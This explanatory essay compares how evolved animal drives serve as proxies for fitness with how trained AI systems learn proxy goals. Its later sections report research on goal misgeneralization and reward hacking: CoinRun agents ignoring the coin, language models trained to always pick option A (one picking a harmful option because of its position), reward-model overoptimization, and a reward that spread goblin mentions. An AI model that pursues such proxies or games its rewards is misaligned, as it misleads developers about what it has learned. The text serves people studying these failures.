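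Augustine Kong and colleagues tracked genetic change among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, using a score that combined many variants associated with longer schooling. People with higher scores tended to have fewer children and to have them later, and the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations a decade. Over the same period Icelanders spent far longer at school, so social change affected schooling much more than selection did, and in the opposite direction.

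An older case suggests that selection can sometimes act faster. On Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec, women's average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22 over 140 years. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues reconstructed family trees from church records and attributed a substantial part of this change to genes. But relatives also share customs and property, and researchers cannot fully separate the effects of these from genetic inheritance using family trees.

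These studies concern schooling, the timing of births and the number of children, so they don't show that a stronger wish for children is spreading. Selection could instead favour impulsiveness, religious commitment or a dislike of contraception, all of which might lead people to have more children even if they have no desire for descendants.

Culture can have a similar effect without genetic change. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, roughly double in number every 20 years because they have large families and most of their children stay in the church. Their share of the population can grow for as long as both habits last, even if their genes for wanting children are no different from their neighbours'.

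## Were the drives accurate guides to fitness in ancestral conditions?

Asphalt roads, diet drinks and the contraceptive pill are recent, so the trouble they cause doesn't show how well people's and animals' drives worked before they existed. "Accurate" can also mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Standard | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated proxy | Following the proxy usually raised fitness | Measurements of the proxy and its payoff in many natural cases |
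| Exact proxy | The drive favoured the same action as fitness would in every situation the animal met | A survey of those situations (one with a better action available is enough to refute the claim) |
| Best available rule | No inherited variant open to the population would have done better | A comparison of the variants' reproductive success, or a calculation of what each would gain and lose |

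The reed warbler shows that a rule can be the best available without being exact. Common cuckoos lay single eggs in the nests of this small songbird, and the newly hatched cuckoo pushes out the warblers' eggs and chicks. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, calculated whether warblers should try to remove a cuckoo egg that closely resembles their own. Warblers that try to remove it pick the wrong egg 30 per cent of the time, and they often crack one of their own in the process. The table gives the average number of their own young they can still raise.

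| Rule | Nest without a cuckoo egg | Nest with a cuckoo egg |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every egg | 4 | 0 |
| Reject odd-looking eggs | 3.6 | 1.75 |

If cuckoos lay in a share p of nests, rejection pays when:

3.6(1 − p) + 1.75p > 4(1 − p)

Warblers do better by rejecting cuckoo eggs when cuckoos lay in more than about 19 per cent of nests. Across Britain the figure is about 6 per cent, so accepting leaves an average of 3.76 of the warblers' own eggs and rejecting leaves 3.49. Accepting is therefore the better rule there, even though the warblers lose all their own eggs in each nest where a cuckoo has laid.

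Accepting a cuckoo's egg is not strictly the best response for a warbler's fitness, because removing the egg would be better. But a warbler that pursued fitness itself would also accept the egg if it had the same eyesight. Some of an animal's errors come from a lack of information, and the animal would make them whatever it was trying to achieve.

### Cuckoo chicks

Even hosts that reject odd eggs keep feeding a cuckoo chick until it is six times their own weight. Experiments only partly support the claim, made by many writers, that the chick is a supernormal stimulus.

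Reed warblers respond to a cuckoo chick's begging calls, not just its size. When Davies and his co-workers put single blackbird or song thrush chicks, as heavy as a cuckoo chick, into reed warbler nests, the warblers fed them less than they would feed a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played cuckoo begging calls, the warblers fed these chicks as much as they would feed a cuckoo. Recordings of a reed warbler brood had the same effect. A single cuckoo chick calls about 5.6 times a second, compared with about 3.6 times for a brood of reed warblers and about 0.3 times for one reed warbler chick.

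In 1999 Rebecca Kilner, David Noble and Nick Davies explained why a cuckoo chick might need to call faster than a brood of reed warblers. Reed warbler parents adjust their feeding to both the open mouths they see and the calls they hear, which together indicate the chicks' need more accurately than either does alone. A cuckoo has only one mouth to show, so it makes up for the weaker visual signal with extra calling. This exaggerated call brings it only about as much food as an average brood would get. The parents' response works much as it would in an ordinary nest, except that it no longer helps any of their own offspring.

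Noble and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)*, tested an obvious candidate for a supernormal stimulus, the cuckoo's bright red mouth, by reddening the mouths of some robin, dunnock and reed warbler chicks. Parents gave these chicks no more food than their nestmates, and reddening the mouths of entire reed warbler broods made no difference either. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, object that earlier experiments did not account for how birds see colour. A mouth that looks redder to a person may not look redder to a warbler, so the tests are stronger evidence against a preference for this particular red than against mouth colour having any effect.

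Cuckoo begging calls don't increase feeding in every species. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, tested barn swallows in north-eastern China, where cuckoos rarely use swallow nests. They expected cuckoo calls to make the swallows feed their young more often. Instead, males made fewer feeding visits during cuckoo calls than during swallow calls or silence, whether the recorded cuckoos had grown up in reed warbler nests or in a swallow nest. Females fed their young less only when they heard cuckoos from reed warbler nests.

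The experiment has some weaknesses. The recordings from a swallow nest came from one chick, which was older than the others, and both kinds of cuckoo call were quieter than the swallow calls. The lower volume might explain why cuckoo calls drew a weaker response than swallow calls, but not why males fed less than when the speaker was silent. The swallow calls didn't reliably increase feeding either, so playing extra calls near a nest may be a poor way to measure what stimulates this species.

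Results are mixed for other species that cuckoos rarely or never use as hosts. Tian and colleagues cite an experiment in which cuckoo calls made red-winged blackbirds, an American species, bring more food. Rivers (2014) found that Bell's vireos, small American songbirds, fed a single foreign chick less than a normal brood of four, and the foreign chicks suffered as a result. A begging call that manipulates one species can fail with another, so a loud chick can't always exploit a parental drive.

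Davies describes the biologist Arnon Lotem's explanation for why hosts don't learn what their own chicks look like. If a bird learned the appearance of its first brood and rejected any different chick afterwards, a cuckoo in that first nest would teach it to recognise only cuckoos, and it would reject its own young for the rest of its life. Accepting every chick does better than this learning rule.

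Lotem compares only two rules, and others are possible. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, note that some hosts recognise and reject foreign chicks. So accepting every chick may be the best rule available to reed warblers, but not to every host.

### Orchids that attract males

According to *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)*, about a third of orchid species attract pollinators without rewarding them. In at least 22 genera, the flowers attract male insects by resembling females, mainly in scent. A male picks up or delivers pollen as he courts the flower or tries to mate with it.

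An orchid that mimics the scent of female bees may attract males better with an imperfect copy than with an exact one. Vereecken and Schiestl (2008), in *The evolution of imperfect floral mimicry*, found that male bees responded more strongly to an orchid's scent than to the scent of the local females it resembled. They attribute this to the orchid's scent being similar to the females' but new to the males. If so, the orchid has evolved a supernormal stimulus without human intervention.

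Gaskett, Winnick and Herberstein, in *Orchid sexual deceit provokes ejaculation*, reported that insects often waste sperm by mating with Australian tongue orchids. In *Sexually deceptive orchids elicit sperm wastage*, Brunton Martin (2020) describes experiments in which she and her colleagues let some male wasps mate with an orchid, stopped others, and then counted the sperm each male had left. The males that had mated with a flower had significantly less. Males from places where the orchids grew left less sperm on a flower than males from elsewhere. They may have been wary of orchids, or the many female-like scents may have led them to save sperm for further matings.

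The deception can also harm female wasps. Wong and Schiestl (2002), in *How an orchid harms its pollinator*, studied another Australian orchid and its wasp. Males couldn't distinguish the flower's scent from a female's, but they learned to avoid places where the orchids grew, and so missed real females there. Females among orchids attracted fewer males than females on their own, and no male tried to mate with them.

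*Sexually deceptive orchids with distinct flower morphologies elicit different behaviours* (de Jager, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which wasps' visits fell sharply within four minutes of a flower appearing at a new spot, but the wasps seemed to avoid the spot for no more than a day. Forgetting quickly may be sensible if a female could be there the next day.

The males' attraction to the scent could be the best rule available, even though it is plainly not an exact proxy for finding a mate. Suppose a mating gains a male B offspring on average, and a mistaken visit to a flower loses him C. He gains on average by responding when the chance that the scent comes from a female is greater than C/(B + C). If B is 100 times C, he should respond even if only one scent in a hundred comes from a female. Wasting sperm on a flower raises C, which makes caution more worthwhile.

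The wasps' breeding system may also limit the harm to the population. Brunton Martin points out that female wasps that receive no sperm can still produce sons from unfertilised eggs. Most insects that pollinate sexually deceptive orchids share this system.

### Conflict between the sexes

Members of the same species can exploit one another's drives too. Female long-tailed dance flies don't hunt, and seem to depend for protein on the dead insects that males give them during mating. Before joining a mating swarm, a female swallows air to inflate sacs along her abdomen, so that she looks as though she is carrying large, ripe eggs. She also holds her feathery legs beside her body, which makes her look even bigger from below.

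In *Sexual selection on multiple female ornaments in dance flies*, Murray, Wheeler and colleagues (2018) printed 25 female silhouettes on clear plastic and hung a few at a time in wild swarms. Over ten mornings they counted 1,479 approaches by males carrying food. Males preferred larger abdomens and larger leg scales, but abdomen size had almost three times as much effect, and the leg scales mattered only when the abdomen was small. Some silhouettes had legs twice as large as any in nature, so the experiment also tested a supernormal feature.

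Abdomen size still gives a male some information about a female's eggs. Murray and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in egg size. In a related species whose females don't inflate their abdomens, it accounted for 72 per cent. The difference suggests that inflation has made abdomen size a less reliable guide but still a useful one, although two species can differ for many reasons, and another study of the inflating species put the figure at 49 per cent. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Deceived, but not Betrayed* describes later research suggesting that the ornaments exaggerate differences in females' condition. A male may therefore misjudge how ripe a female's eggs are but still end up with a well-fed mate.

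Approaching a silhouette isn't the same as mating, either. In an earlier study of the same species, females with medium-sized ornaments were the most likely to mate. Males may correct some of their errors at close range, or they may avoid the most attractive females because those females mate with many rivals.

William Rice's 1996 experiment with fruit flies shows how much an animal's responses can depend on continued evolution. Rice bred the flies so that males passed nearly all their genes to their sons, while the females in each generation came from a separate stock that did not evolve with them. After dozens of generations, the males were better at competing for fertilisations, and females that mated with them died sooner. These females mated again more often, and the males' seminal fluid was more toxic. The females' responses had become less suited to their mates because the males had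 evolved and the females had not.

In 1999 Brett Holland and Rice instead removed the conflict by giving each female a single, randomly chosen mate in each of many generations, so a male that harmed his mate had fewer offspring himself. Males became less harmful, females became less resistant to harm, and these populations reproduced faster than those in which several males competed for each female.

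### Do the errors last?

Davies finds evidence for two explanations of why hosts accept cuckoo eggs. Acceptance may be a temporary mistake that selection has not yet had time to correct, or it may be stable because rejecting eggs can also reduce the host's fitness.

Hosts can evolve defences against cuckoos. Birds that feed their chicks seeds are unsuitable hosts, and cuckoos can't easily reach birds that nest in holes. Both kinds of bird reject few foreign eggs, so rejection in the cuckoo's usual hosts probably evolved in response to cuckoos.

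The best evidence for a lag comes from the brown-headed cowbird, a North American bird that also lays in other species' nests. It spread widely as farmers cleared the forests over the past two centuries. Davies reports that Hosoi and Rothstein compared old hosts, which live in grassland and scrub, with forest species that have met cowbirds only recently. Old hosts reject more cowbird eggs, and among them, the species that a cowbird chick harms most reject the most. New hosts show no such pattern. Accepting strange eggs was presumably harmless for them until cowbirds arrived, so this is a mismatch like those that people cause directly, except that the new danger is another bird.

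Acceptance can also last indefinitely. In a model by Takasu and colleagues, cuckoos decline as rejection spreads among their hosts. Fewer nests then contain a cuckoo egg, so rejection may stop being worthwhile before every host rejects. The host population can settle into a mix of accepters and rejecters. Some small-billed hosts of cowbirds can't remove the thick-shelled cowbird egg, so they must either accept it or abandon the nest.

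The dunnock's behaviour is harder to explain. It accepts the cuckoo's brown, speckled eggs even though its own are plain blue. Cuckoos parasitise dunnocks at rates similar to those for other British hosts. Davies treats such cases as possible examples of evolutionary lag, but selection would also favour acceptance if rejecting eggs greatly reduced the host's own breeding success.

Some cuckoo hosts adjust their defences within their lifetimes. At Wicken Fen in England, the share of reed warbler nests with a cuckoo egg fell from 22 per cent in 1985 to between 2 and 6 per cent in 1995–97. Over this period, the share of nests where warblers rejected eggs unlike their own fell from 75 to 25 per cent. Davies concludes that genetic change was probably too slow to explain this, and that the birds were responding to the lower risk.

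Li and colleagues found a faster adjustment in grey bushchats, a common cuckoo host in south-western China. Only 1 of 18 pairs rejected a blue model egg. Of 11 other pairs that had already rejected a white egg, 6 rejected the blue one. The samples are small, and the second group was given the blue egg later in incubation, after more time to learn what their own eggs looked like.

It is less clear which cues the birds use to judge the risk. Davies reports that reed warblers rejected more model eggs after seeing a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. But Štětková, Šulc and colleagues conclude in *Egg mimicry, not the sight of a common cuckoo, is the cue* that hosts respond to the egg's appearance rather than to the sight of a cuckoo.

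These adjustments can make a response more accurate but still not exact. As cuckoos became rarer at Wicken Fen, the warblers were right to become more tolerant, but the few pairs that still had a cuckoo egg became more likely to raise the cuckoo.

### Sex without conception in other primates

Like people, other primates often have sex that can't lead to conception. Such sex can increase fitness in other ways, so it doesn't necessarily show that sexual desire was always an inexact proxy for fitness.

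Among Hanuman langurs, a new male that takes over a group may kill infants, which makes their mothers fertile again sooner. In the 1970s Sarah Hrdy observed that females sometimes mated with such males while pregnant. She suggested that this confused the males about who had fathered the infants and made them less likely to attack. In 1999 Carola Borries and colleagues reported DNA tests on langurs in Nepal. None of the presumed killers had fathered the infant that died. This fits Hrdy's explanation, but it doesn't show how many infants females save by mating while pregnant.

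Female bonobos often rub their genitals together, especially around food. Liza Moscovice and colleagues studied wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of Congo and found that females stayed closer to their partners after sex with another female than after sex with a male. They also had higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. Females that had sex together more often also supported each other more often in conflicts. Such alliances could plausibly help a female feed and protect her young.

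Male rhesus macaques on an island off Puerto Rico mount one another. Jackson Clive and colleagues observed 236 of these free-ranging males over three years. They estimated that genes accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in this behaviour, and found no sign that mounting other males reduced a male's number of offspring. Males that mounted each other were more likely to be allies in fights.

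Some behaviours have no known fitness benefit. Female Japanese macaques form temporary sexual partnerships with one another. Paul Vasey looked for evidence that they did so to gain allies, settle disputes or get help with infants, but found little. He concluded that the behaviour was sexually motivated and probably a by-product of other adaptations. A by-product can persist if it reduces reproduction only slightly, or if the genes behind it increase reproduction in other ways.

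Counting the sexual acts that don't lead to conception therefore can't measure how inaccurate sexual desire is, because in some of these cases an animal that pursued only conception would have left fewer descendants. To show that the drive was inexact, researchers would need to find occasions when an animal could have left more descendants by doing something else.

### The human past

It is hard to find occasions when ancestral humans' drives diverged from fitness. Researchers can learn something from bones and tools about what people ate and how they died, and they can learn from genomes which variants spread. They can't tell from either how many children a person would have had with a slightly weaker appetite or a stronger wish for a family.

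Living foragers offer indirect evidence, but it can be hard to establish even which birth spacing leaves women with the most surviving children. In 1986 Nicholas Blurton Jones argued that the long gaps between !Kung births did so. Mothers carried infants and food over long distances, and a shorter gap would have meant a heavier load. But Renee Pennington and Henry Harpending found no sign that !Kung women with more births lost a larger share of their children. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado found that Aché women in Paraguay who had more births had more surviving children.

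Healthier women may both have more babies and keep more of them alive, so these results don't establish that women could have increased their fitness by having babies faster. A less healthy woman who tried to keep the same pace might lose children or die herself. To test whether faster births would have increased fitness, researchers would have to know how the same woman would have fared with different birth intervals.

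People seem to lose sexual interest in those they grow up with, which normally prevents them from having children with siblings. In parts of Taiwan, families used to adopt a baby girl and raise her as a future wife for their son. Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who met as adults. His findings show that the cue is childhood contact and that it can mislead people about who their relatives are, but they don't show how often it misled foragers.

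#### Was there one ancestral environment?

Some accounts of human drives refer to an "environment of evolutionary adaptedness", a term the psychiatrist John Bowlby introduced in 1969. Popular versions describe it as life in small bands on the African savannah during the last ice ages. In 1998 the anthropologist William Irons objected that no single environment shaped all human traits. He proposed looking instead at the "adaptively relevant environment", only the features of the surroundings that a particular adaptation needs to work.

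A taste for sweetness is an accurate guide to fitness only if sweet things are nourishing, whether they grow in a forest or on a savannah. Childhood contact works as a cue of kinship wherever siblings grow up together, as most still do in modern cities. City life can therefore differ from ancestral conditions in ways that matter for one drive but not for another.

The biologist Kevin Laland and the psychologist Gillian Brown argued in 2006 that people change their surroundings to suit themselves, for instance by building shelters, cooking and storing food. They therefore expect people to be better adapted to modern life than the image of a Stone Age mind in a modern world suggests. They cite the growth of the human population as evidence that human behaviour has remained largely adaptive.

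Population growth is weak evidence about whether any particular drive serves fitness. A population can grow because fewer children die, even if some drives have become less useful. Many populations now have too few births to replace themselves. The environments people build don't always serve fitness either, because the makers of snacks and contraceptives respond to what people want.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who did much to popularise Bowlby's term, had already defined it in 1990 as a statistical combination of the selection pressures that shaped a trait, rather than a place or a period. This definition answers much of Irons's objection and is close to the trait-by-trait definition that Lloyd and colleagues use. But under this definition, drives are less likely to have been exact guides to fitness. If people's ancestors lived through droughts and plenty, in forests and on coasts, a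 drive that was right on average could have been wrong in many situations.

### Are drives more accurate when nobody exploits them?

In the Game of Presence, reactors reached the ideal effort once the actors stopped evolving. This suggests that drives should be less accurate where another organism benefits from triggering them.

Some results from real animals support this. Holland and Rice's flies reproduced faster once males could no longer gain by harming their mates. In dance flies, abdomen size is a poorer guide to egg size in the species whose females inflate their abdomens.

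A West African shrub may have exploited the taste for sweetness before the food industry did. Its fruit contains brazzein, a protein far sweeter than sugar that supplies almost no energy. Animals that eat the fruit can spread its seeds, so the plant may gain the benefit of a sugary fruit without making the sugar. In 2016 Elaine Guevara and colleagues reported that gorillas have changes in a taste-receptor gene that may prevent them from tasting brazzein. These changes may be an evolved defence, if the plant did evolve to mislead primates.

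Other evidence points the opposite way, showing that a cue can be unreliable even when nothing exploits it. Insects died in natural tar pits long before people built roads, and some still lay their eggs in ponds full of fish, although neither the tar nor the pond gains from attracting them.

Exploitation can also make responses more precise. Species that cuckoos have never been able to parasitise accept most of the odd eggs that experimenters put in their nests, while many regular hosts have evolved to notice small differences in colour and speckling. Some hosts also seem to have evolved eggs that look more alike within a clutch and differ more between females, which makes a foreign egg easier to spot. A regular host can therefore recognise its own eggs much better than a bird with no history of cuckoo parasitism, but still lose more of its young to cuckoos.

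## Do trained AI systems fail in the same way?

Researchers can write down an AI system's objective, generate its training situations by computer, change one feature and train it again. They can't do the equivalent for ancestral foragers, because nobody can list every situation the foragers met or rerun their evolution with more poisonous berries.

Many of these experiments use reinforcement learning. A program called an agent acts in a simulated world and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The reward corresponds to fitness, and the goal that the agent ends up pursuing corresponds to a drive. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) points out that developers choose the reward directly but not the goal.

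Textbooks still use humans to illustrate the problem. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), pleasure, love and curiosity went together with having more offspring in the environment where humans evolved, but they no longer do. That past link is hard to check in humans, but experimenters can build a similar one into an agent's training.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes two ways for an AI system to acquire a wrong goal. In goal misspecification, the training objective fails to capture what the developers want. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training, and competently pursues it in new situations. Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the objective is perfect, and both can happen together.

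### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A computer generates each level from a number, so researchers can make as many levels as they like and know which ones an agent has trained on.

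Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on game levels where a coin was always beside the right-hand wall. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end took the same moves in every training level, so going right was an exact proxy for reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

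An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. When just 2 per cent of levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed the coin much less often, and larger shares reduced the failures further.

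The goal the agents had learned is harder to identify. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests "go right" rather than "go to the wall". But the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. One training run had therefore produced two different proxies that did not depend on the coin.

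An agent can learn an inexact proxy. In another game, agents received a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were nearly always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. This resembles a taste for sugar that evolved where sugar was scarce.

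### Monsters and shields

A learned goal can fail even when nothing new appears. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a grid world where each apple earned a point and each collision with a monster lost one. Agents could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed any monster that ran into them. Each training game lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present.

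The researchers then let the games run for 200 steps. By the later steps the agents had often destroyed every monster, which made shields useless, but they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step games, because both had experienced a world without monsters.

The original agents had received enough information to tell the two goals apart, since they never earned a point for a shield. But collecting shields worked well enough in short games that training didn't remove the habit. The failure was also partial, because the agents collected fewer shields and more apples than they would have if they had always preferred shields.

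### How many corrective examples does training need?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why a few corrective examples may not be enough. Suppose an agent scores between 0 and 1 on each level, and the proxy conflicts with the intended goal in a share α of training levels. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most α from its average score. If the goals conflict in one level in a thousand, the agent can still average 0.999, and training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible score may never correct it.

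They tested this in three maze games, varying α from 0.001 to 10 per cent. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents kept pursuing the proxy until α reached about 10 per cent in two of the games and about 1 per cent in the third, so the 2 per cent that helped so much in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

The researchers also tried training on levels with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score on that level. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the algorithm repeats those levels. In the game with cheese in a corner, every version of this method worked when α was 1 per cent, while ordinary training failed. The best version worked in all three games at every α above zero, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible score. With a cruder estimate, one version did worse than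 ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

### Which goal does an agent learn?

When several goals fit the training equally well, an agent may still behave consistently in new situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross. The agents would have earned the same reward by going to crosses, to red things or to any object. Brown and Young then tested 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

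Brown and Young tested whether each agent's choices were consistent. They used some of the agent's choices to give each object a score, then used the scores to predict the rest. They correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of pairs. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. In one of Langosco's mazes, however, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. The preferred feature evidently depends on the agent and its training.

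Some agents then trained on a second goal. Features of the first goal kept some of their value for the agent, even when they played no part in the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned to value the second goal's new feature less than it otherwise would have. This resembles blocking, in which an animal that has already learned that a light predicts an outcome learns less about a tone later presented with the light.

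### Language models that choose option A

In the closest language-model counterpart of CoinRun, the correct answer's position in a list corresponds to the end of the level. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into questions with four options. They trained language models on 1,266 questions whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them on 135 new questions with the answers in random positions. Every reward in training was correct, but a model that always chose A would earn as much reward as one that solved every problem.

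Many of the smaller models learned to choose A. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) chose A 99 per cent of the time and got 26 per cent of the answers right, about the same as guessing. When trained on shuffled answers instead, the same model chose A 33 per cent of the time and got 67 per cent right. Larger Qwen models stayed accurate despite the biased training. They may have solved the problems well enough from the start that the shortcut would have added little reward, but the experiment does not establish this.

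Some models still worked out the right answer and then chose the wrong option. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the measured rate was 66 per cent of questions when another language model judged the reasoning, but only 19 per cent with a simpler check of the final number. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though both rates were far higher than after training on shuffled answers.

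The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 general academic questions, the smaller Qwen model chose A about 72 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 24 to 32 per cent after unbiased training. In a single moral dilemma, it chose the harmful option in 84 per cent of samples when that option was A and in none when it was B, because it had learned to favour the position rather than the harm.

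A developer can break such a link by shuffling the answers, but other links are harder to break. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system that learns from correct labels whether computer code works. The system might learn to predict the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Training could separate these goals only by including correctly labeled code that the engineer would misjudge.

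### Answers that score too well

In trained AI systems, the nearest counterpart of a supernormal stimulus is an answer that a reward model scores above a better one. A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they will prefer. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's scores correspond to the gull's preference for certain eggs, people's judgement to fitness, and the search for high-scoring answers to Baerends and Drent's search for dummy eggs that the gull would prefer.

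Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this search goes further. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then searched for answers that a smaller model scored highly and checked how the gold model scored them.

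One method, known as best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the answers from the original model's usual output with a standard quantity, the KL divergence. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, and its square root is the distance d. The gold score, R, followed this curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it curves downward. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

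| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

The smaller model's own score keeps rising. Choosing from 150 answers gives a real improvement, but choosing from 22,000 loses part of that improvement. Gao and colleagues found the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, described by R = d(α − β log d).

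The smaller model's score could differ from the gold score because of two kinds of error. The first is random noise, which gives some answers high scores by luck. Under simple assumptions about the noise, this makes the gold score rise more slowly but never fall. The second is error on answers unlike those in the smaller model's training data, and Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to this. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, the model may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length stops helping. This is much like Staddon's account of giant eggs, since nothing in training penalised extreme length.

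Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves, and fitted the same formula to them, in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

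In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that more data helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the score were proportional to √(log M), going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about a quarter. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) fitted barely better than log M (R² of 0.992 against 0.990), but both fitted far better than a straight line.

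### A reward that favoured goblins

A reward can also be wrong from the start. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. The cause was a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned such creatures above other answers to the same problem.

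The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. During training, though, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. Developers had misspecified the reward, and the habit the model learned then spread beyond the setting where they had rewarded it.

The experiments therefore differ in whether anything had to change after training:

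| Case | Reward in training | Change that exposed or caused the failure |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Correct, with an exact proxy | The coin moved |
| Option A | Correct, with an exact proxy | The answers moved |
| Monsters and shields | Correct, with a nearly exact proxy | Monster-free periods became common |
| Keys and chests | Correct, with an inexact proxy | Keys became plentiful |
| Learned reward models | Approximate from the start | The search itself produced unfamiliar answers |
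| Goblins | Wrong from the start | None needed |

CoinRun and option A show that a proxy that matches the goal exactly in training can fail when conditions change. The experimenters arranged that match, so these cases cannot show that human drives ever matched fitness exactly.

### Where the comparison with evolution is weak

Unlike evolution, AI training usually calculates which small change to each of a network's parameters would improve its score, then changes them all together. Mutations arise whether or not they would help, and selection can only favour some of the resulting organisms over others. Evolution also works less directly. *Scheming AIs* (2023) notes that it selects genomes that build brains that learn values, not the values themselves. A human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, which is far too little to specify each of the brain's trillions of connections.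 AI training sets a network's connections directly.

The comparison would be closer if evolution had acted on whole brains that could already represent a goal such as genetic fitness. Language models are closer to this case than the CoinRun agents because, unlike those agents, they learn about human goals from text before reinforcement learning begins.

Training and evolution also differ in the feedback they give. An agent in the monster game earns a point for each apple, while selection depends on how many offspring an animal has over its whole life, which is also affected by luck and all its other traits. A mayfly receives no signal when her eggs die on a road. A reward changes the behaviour of the individual that receives it, so in this respect it is more like the pleasure of eating than like fitness. An agent's learned goal may therefore have more in common with an acquired taste than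 with an inborn drive.

Natural selection has no designer whose intentions could go unmet, so it has no close counterpart to a misspecified reward. A better parallel is an animal breeder who selects for the wrong trait.

Developers can also retrain a system, and they can add displaced coins to its training before anyone uses it, whereas selection can't prepare a species for roads or contraceptives in advance. But developers have to think of the relevant situations, or have a program that generates them, and know what to reward there.

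Retraining may not remove what a system has learned. Mishra and colleagues gave their biased models 200 more training steps with shuffled answers. The Qwen model with 3 billion parameters almost stopped contradicting its own reasoning, but two of the three 1.5-billion-parameter versions still chose A on about 84 per cent of the general academic questions. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to that model's coding tool to suppress mentions of goblins.

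## Did the drives miss fitness because it was hard to encode or because conditions changed?

Inclusive fitness takes one sentence to define, and selection has acted on differences in it for as long as life has existed. Humans can understand the concept, yet almost nobody tries to maximise their own inclusive fitness. Some researchers who worry about advanced AI cite this as evidence that training a system on an objective, even a simple one, doesn't make the system pursue that objective. They often draw on both the complexity and generalization explanations, although the two have different implications for AI.

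### The argument from human evolution

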